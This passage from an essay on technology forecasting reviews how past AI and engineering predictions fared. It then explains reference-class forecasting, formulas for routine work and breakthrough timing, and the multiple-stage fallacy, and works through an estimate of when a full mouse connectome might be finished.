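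*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* reports one of the few direct tests. Its researchers gave AI agents questions from two unpublished projects and had the original authors review the resulting papers. Beforehand, 12 of the coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would satisfy the reviewers. Their median estimate was between 20% and 30%, and seven thought a lack of creativity and judgment would be the most likely cause of failure. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. If each paper had a 25% chance of success, both would fail 56% of the time, so the result is consistent with the forecast but is a weak test of it.

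It also fits both sides of the argument. Agents that can do the engineering could save researchers a lot of time even if people still have to choose the questions, but METR's study of developers shows that such savings can be smaller than they feel. AI probably now speeds up parts of AI research, but it isn't clear whether it has sped up the whole enough to make the usual trends misleading. Anyone who gives a date that depends on this speed-up should say how large they assume it is.

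The table sorts the main cases by what people were forecasting.

| Type of forecast | Case | Forecast | Result | Direction and size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI or beyond | Good, 1962 | 1978 | not reached by then | too optimistic, by decades |
| Winning a game | Simon on chess, 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | too optimistic, 30 years |
| Winning a game | Hsu on Go, 2007 | about 2017 | 2016 | too pessimistic, about 1 year |
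| Winning a game | Coulom on Go, 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | too pessimistic, about 8 years |
| Benchmark score | MATH, 2021 contest | 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% | too pessimistic, 38 points |
| Benchmark score | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2025 panel | 14% in 2026 | at least 33% | too pessimistic, at least 19 points |
| Exam result | Olympiad gold by July 2025, 2022 tournament | 2.3% or 8.6% chance | happened | too pessimistic, though one event can't show by how much |
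| Length of task | METR's 80% horizon, 2026 panel | 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3 h 06 min by May | probably too pessimistic, size not yet known |
| Pace of progress | *AI 2027*, first predictions | full forecast pace | 65%, later 75% | too optimistic, by a quarter to a third |
| Date for a set of tests | Metaculus, early 2024 | about 2026 | moved to August 2028 | probably too optimistic, size not yet known |
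| Commercial use | Ford's self-driving cars, 2016 | by 2021 | venture closed in 2022 | too optimistic, goal abandoned |
| Effect on work | METR's developers, 2025 | 24% less time | 19% more time | too optimistic, 43 points |
| Human-level AI or beyond | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 | not yet due | can't be scored |

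## How to estimate a date for a goal nobody has reached

Nobody can yet score most of the forecasts people want to use, including the expert panel's date of 2050 for AGI. But readers can check whether the forecaster used a method that avoids the usual mistakes. Some of these methods have a measured track record, while others are simple arithmetic whose results are only as accurate as the guesses that go into them.

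### Reference-class forecasting

To correct for the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed forecasting from the results of similar projects instead of from the plan. Flyvbjerg later turned this into reference-class forecasting, a procedure for public works. A planner picks a group of finished projects of the same kind and works out how far each one exceeded its estimate. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planner increases the new project's estimate by the overrun that 80% of the past projects didn't exceed.

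The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. It told planners to add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. The figures for roads were 15% and 32%. Reviewers soon applied the railway figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of £320 million. The reviewers estimated £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. The city never built that line as proposed, so nobody can say who was closer. The tram line it opened in 2014 cost £776 million, against a budget of £545 million for a longer route.

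Planners can adjust dates in the same way. After a 2002 review of 50 large public projects, the British Treasury recommended adding up to 4% to the estimated time for an ordinary building and up to 54% for a project that develops new equipment.

The method has done well in the few tests that researchers have run. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke of Ghent University tried it on 56 projects, mostly in construction. It forecast cost and duration more accurately than simulating the plan or extrapolating from a project's progress so far. Farmer and Lafond do something similar for technologies. They used the errors in forecasts for dozens of technologies to estimate about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

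The hard part is choosing the reference class. Suppose a team plans to map a mouse brain in ten years. NASA's missions had a median schedule overrun of 35%, which would extend the plan to 13.5 years. The Treasury's allowance for new equipment would extend it to as much as 15.4 years. The genome project took 13 years of a planned 15, and at that rate the mouse team would need less than nine. Adding NASA's 35% to the genome project's schedule in 1990 would have moved its forecast finish from the end of 2005 to early 2011, making a fairly good forecast about five years worse.

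 A forecaster can at least choose the classes before doing the sums, try several, and report how far apart the answers are.

A reference class should also include abandoned projects. About 40% of the teams comparable to Kahneman's textbook group never finished, and the rest took seven to ten years. If the finishers were spread evenly over those three years, half of all the teams would have finished by 9.5 years. The median for the finishers alone would be 8.5 years.

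### Separating grind from insight

Reference classes suit grind, but a forecaster can also calculate the time it will take directly. If a job would take w years at today's pace, and output doubles every T years, it will take

T log₂(1 + 0.69w/T)

years. A hundred-year job takes about 20 years if output doubles every five years, and about 10 if it doubles every two. The tests of trend forecasts apply to this part of the estimate.

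Insight needs a different calculation. Let h be the chance that somebody will make the missing discovery in any given year. The chance that everyone fails for n years in a row is (1 − h)^n, so the chance of a discovery within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

With h at 5%, a discovery has an even chance of coming within 14 years, a 19% chance of coming within 4, and a 13% chance of taking more than 40. A forecast of when an insight will come should therefore allow for much earlier and much later dates than the midpoint.

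The formula assumes that h is the same every year. AI Impacts tested a similar assumption on famous mathematical conjectures and found that the time taken to settle them roughly fitted a constant yearly chance, with half settled in a little over a century. That implies an h of about 0.6%. But a conjecture may become famous partly because it went unproved for so long, so this figure is probably too low for an ordinary problem.

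For a problem with no such record, one old rule estimates the chance of success only from the time already spent on it. After m years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next n years at n/(m + n + 1). Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years without emulating the worm, so the rule gives a 20% chance in the next ten. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used a more elaborate version to estimate about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, counting from the start of AI research in 1956. The simple rule doesn't account for anything else known about the problem, such as whether far more people are now working on it.

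If forecasters are unsure of h, the yearly chance of success, using its average overstates the chance of success over many years. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is 5.5%, which gives a 94% chance of success within 50 years. Calculating the chance for each rate and averaging the two results gives only 70%. Twenty years without success would make the 1% rate much more likely and cut the expected chance for the next year from 5.5% to 2.2%.

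Many goals need an insight before the steady work can begin. If h, the yearly chance of that insight, is 5% and the work then takes ten years, the chance of reaching the goal within 20 years is the chance that the insight comes in the first ten, or 40%.

### Stating the funding

A forecast that depends on money should give one date for each level of spending, and say how likely each level is. If q is the chance that the money arrives, the overall chance of success by a given year is

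q × (chance if funded) + (1 − q) × (chance if not funded).

Keeping the parts separate lets readers replace q when the politics change. It also lets them score the forecast fairly, because they can see which condition came true.

Forecasts for a sudden increase in spending are less certain than forecasts for business as usual. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the errors in Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units ever made. If that total has grown steadily in the past, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

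τ + g²τ²/m,

where m is the number of past yearly changes and g is future growth divided by past growth. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, this is 30 if growth continues as before and 90 if it doubles. The typical error is the square root, so it rises by about 70%. A crash programme takes the forecaster outside the range of past experience, and any mistake about how much experience lowers costs then counts for more.

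### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

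| Step, assuming the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
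| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Nate Silver made a similar calculation in August 2015, when he listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, which made the overall chance 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who list many stages rarely raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for success in the earlier stages, and overlook other possible ways to reach the goal.

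Treating linked steps as independent can greatly understate the chance that they all succeed. For example, ten steps might all depend on how quickly technology advances. There is a 30% chance of fast progress, in which case each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a 70% chance of slow progress, in which case each succeeds 42% of the time. Each step therefore has about a 58% chance overall, and ten independent steps at 58% would all succeed only 0.4% of the time. The true chance is 18%, nearly all of it from the fast case. After five successes, progress is almost certainly fast, so the sixth step has a 93% chance of success.

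Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities already assume success in the earlier steps. They expect a world on track for transformative AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but also to face more regulation and a greater risk of war. This is a good answer in principle, since multiplying probabilities that each assume the earlier steps succeeded is always valid, so a critic has to show that a particular number is wrong.

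The best candidate is the 16% for cost. It rests on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues put a simulated mouse neuron at 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, and at that rate 86 billion human neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The first estimate is at least 300 times higher. The lower one may be wrong too, because simple simulated neurons may leave out something that matters. Raising this step from 16% to 80% would bring the total to only 2%.

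The steps may also count some risks twice. If the 46% for chip production already allows for a war that destroys factories, the 70% for war counts that risk again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that a different order of steps might make more sense in places, though they think it matters little for 2043.

They answer the objection that the list misses some routes by saying that its steps are generic and don't assume a particular design. That is fair for the algorithms, but less so for the speed of learning. Each person has to learn a skill separately, whereas engineers can copy a program that has learned it once, so slow learning might not delay AI for long. Removing that step raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1%. With an estimate this small, an unlisted route with a 5% chance would add more to the total probability than all ten steps together.

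The list is more useful for finding disagreements than for its final number. A forecaster can guard against the fallacy by adding a line for "some other way" and by estimating the overall probability directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate and the product are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

### A worked example: the mouse connectome

A complete map of a mouse brain suits these methods because most of the work is routine and researchers have published estimates of how much there is. The largest brain map so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026).

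The forecast first needs a resolution criterion. Zanichelli and colleagues say a model covers a "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and the same threshold can serve here. The goal is a published map of one adult mouse's brain that includes at least 90% of its neurons and in which an independent check of a random sample finds at least 95% of the connections correct. The 95% is arbitrary, but without an accuracy threshold a team could claim success with a map that nobody had proofread.

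The funding condition is that, from January 2028, funders pay for 20 electron microscopes and 500 full-time proofreaders until the map is done. The Wellcome Trust's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so the proofreaders would cost $35 million to $105 million a year. Existing commitments look too small. The American programme has $150 million in total. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award for work towards complete mammalian brains, but the award isn't a promise to finish one.

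Wellcome estimates that imaging will take five years, which puts the last images in January 2033. If aligning and tracing them takes another year, the earliest possible finish is January 2034. Proofreading of the first images could start in January 2029.

Estimates of the work needed for proofreading vary most, from Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to 1,250 with Google's PATHFINDER software. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Nobody has tried the software on a whole brain, so 10,000 person-years is a reasonable middle figure.

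The table applies the formula for grind under two growth assumptions. The first is based on past progress. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that the first worm connectome took a decade, while about forty years later researchers completed eight in two years. That fortyfold speedup means output doubled about every 7.5 years. The second is based on Payne's hope that the cost of a mouse connectome will fall a hundredfold within five years, which would double output per dollar every nine months.

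| Proofreading needed with the methods available in 2029 | Output doubles every 7.5 years | Output doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 person-years | 2034 | 2034 |
| 3,700 person-years | 2034 | 2034 |
| 10,000 person-years | 2040 | 2034 |
| 100,000 person-years | 2061 | 2034 |

The amount of proofreading greatly affects the date if improvement is slow, but hardly matters if improvement is fast, because imaging then sets the date. The next table starts with 10,000 person-years of proofreading, slow improvement and a finish in 2040, then changes one input at a time.

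| Input | Values tried | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading needed | 1,250 to 100,000 person-years | 2034 to 2061 |
| Number of proofreaders | 2,000 to 100 | 2034 to 2054 |
| Time for output to double | 9 months to 7.5 years | 2034 to 2040 |
| Start of funding | 2028 to 2033 | 2040 to 2045 |
| Share of neurons required | 90% to 100% | 2040 to 2045 |
| Imaging time | 1 to 10 years | 2040 in both cases |

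In the row for the share of neurons, the last tenth is assumed to take as much work as the first nine tenths, as analysts had feared it would for maps of the genome. The start date matters less than it seems to, because software would probably keep improving during a delay.

The estimated date depends most on the amount of proofreading, which researchers may soon be able to measure. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. A project of that size should need about 25 person-years of proofreading if a whole brain needs 1,250, and about 2,000 if a whole brain needs 100,000. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) releases more than 700,000 expert corrections that others can use to train better software.

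The calculation leaves out problems that still need a new insight to solve. E11 Bio warns that tracing neurons over long distances is very hard when ultra-thin slices go missing or get damaged, and nobody has yet sliced a whole mouse brain this finely without serious losses. If the chance of solving this problem were 20% a year from 2028, there would be a 26% chance that it was still unsolved in 2034. Allowing for ordinary delays as well, by adding NASA's median overrun to the six years from 2028, moves even the earliest date to 2036.

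If the funding arrives, an even chance of finishing the map by the late 2030s therefore seems reasonable, with a small chance that the work runs into the 2060s. This estimate overlaps with Wellcome's target of 2033 to 2038 but is later than the MICrONS researchers hoped. Zimmer reported in 2025 that they wanted to finish within a decade. Payne's date of 2029 is impossible under this funding condition, because imaging with electron microscopes would take until 2033. He expects, however, to use light microscopes at a tenth of the cost. If they cut imaging to a year and both proofreading inputs were at their most favourable, the map could be ready in 2030.

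Someone who wants a single probability still has to guess how likely funding is. If the chance of funding is 40%, and the chance of a map by 2040 is 60% with funding and 15% without it, the overall chance is 33%.

### Why a fixed correction is unsafe

The direction of experts' errors depends on the field and on the kind of forecast, so the simple correction of subtracting a few years from their date for pessimism doesn't always work. It would have improved forecasts of solar prices and AI test scores, but made forecasts of nuclear costs, self-driving cars and most official schedules worse.

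Even a real bias may be too small to be worth correcting. Suppose experts name dates that are five years too late on average, and their forecasts typically fall 20 years to either side of that average. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is √(5² + 20²), or 20.6 years. Subtracting five years from every forecast reduces it to 20. In a field where experts' dates are five years too early on average, the same correction raises the typical error to 22.4 years, an increase about three times as large as the reduction in the first case.

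Experts may also have made the correction already. A biologist who has often heard the story of the genome project may name an earlier date because of it, and a reader who then subtracts more years will repeat the correction.

To correct forecasts in a particular field, researchers would need the same sort of record as they would to test for a general bias, but only from that field and for forecasts looking about as far ahead. The record would also need to include many forecasts. If errors vary by 20 years, the average error of 16 independent forecasts is uncertain by about five years, as much as the bias in the example. With 100 forecasts, the uncertainty falls to two years. Researchers should then estimate the correction from the older forecasts and check that it improves the newer ones, because a bias can disappear once people know about it.

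Forecasts of technology costs come closest to this standard. Farmer and Lafond widened the ranges of their forecasts to match past errors, which makes the forecasts less certain without moving them earlier or later. Few other fields have begun to collect the evidence. Open Philanthropy decided to keep making long-range probabilistic forecasts about its own grants so that it could eventually learn how accurate they were.
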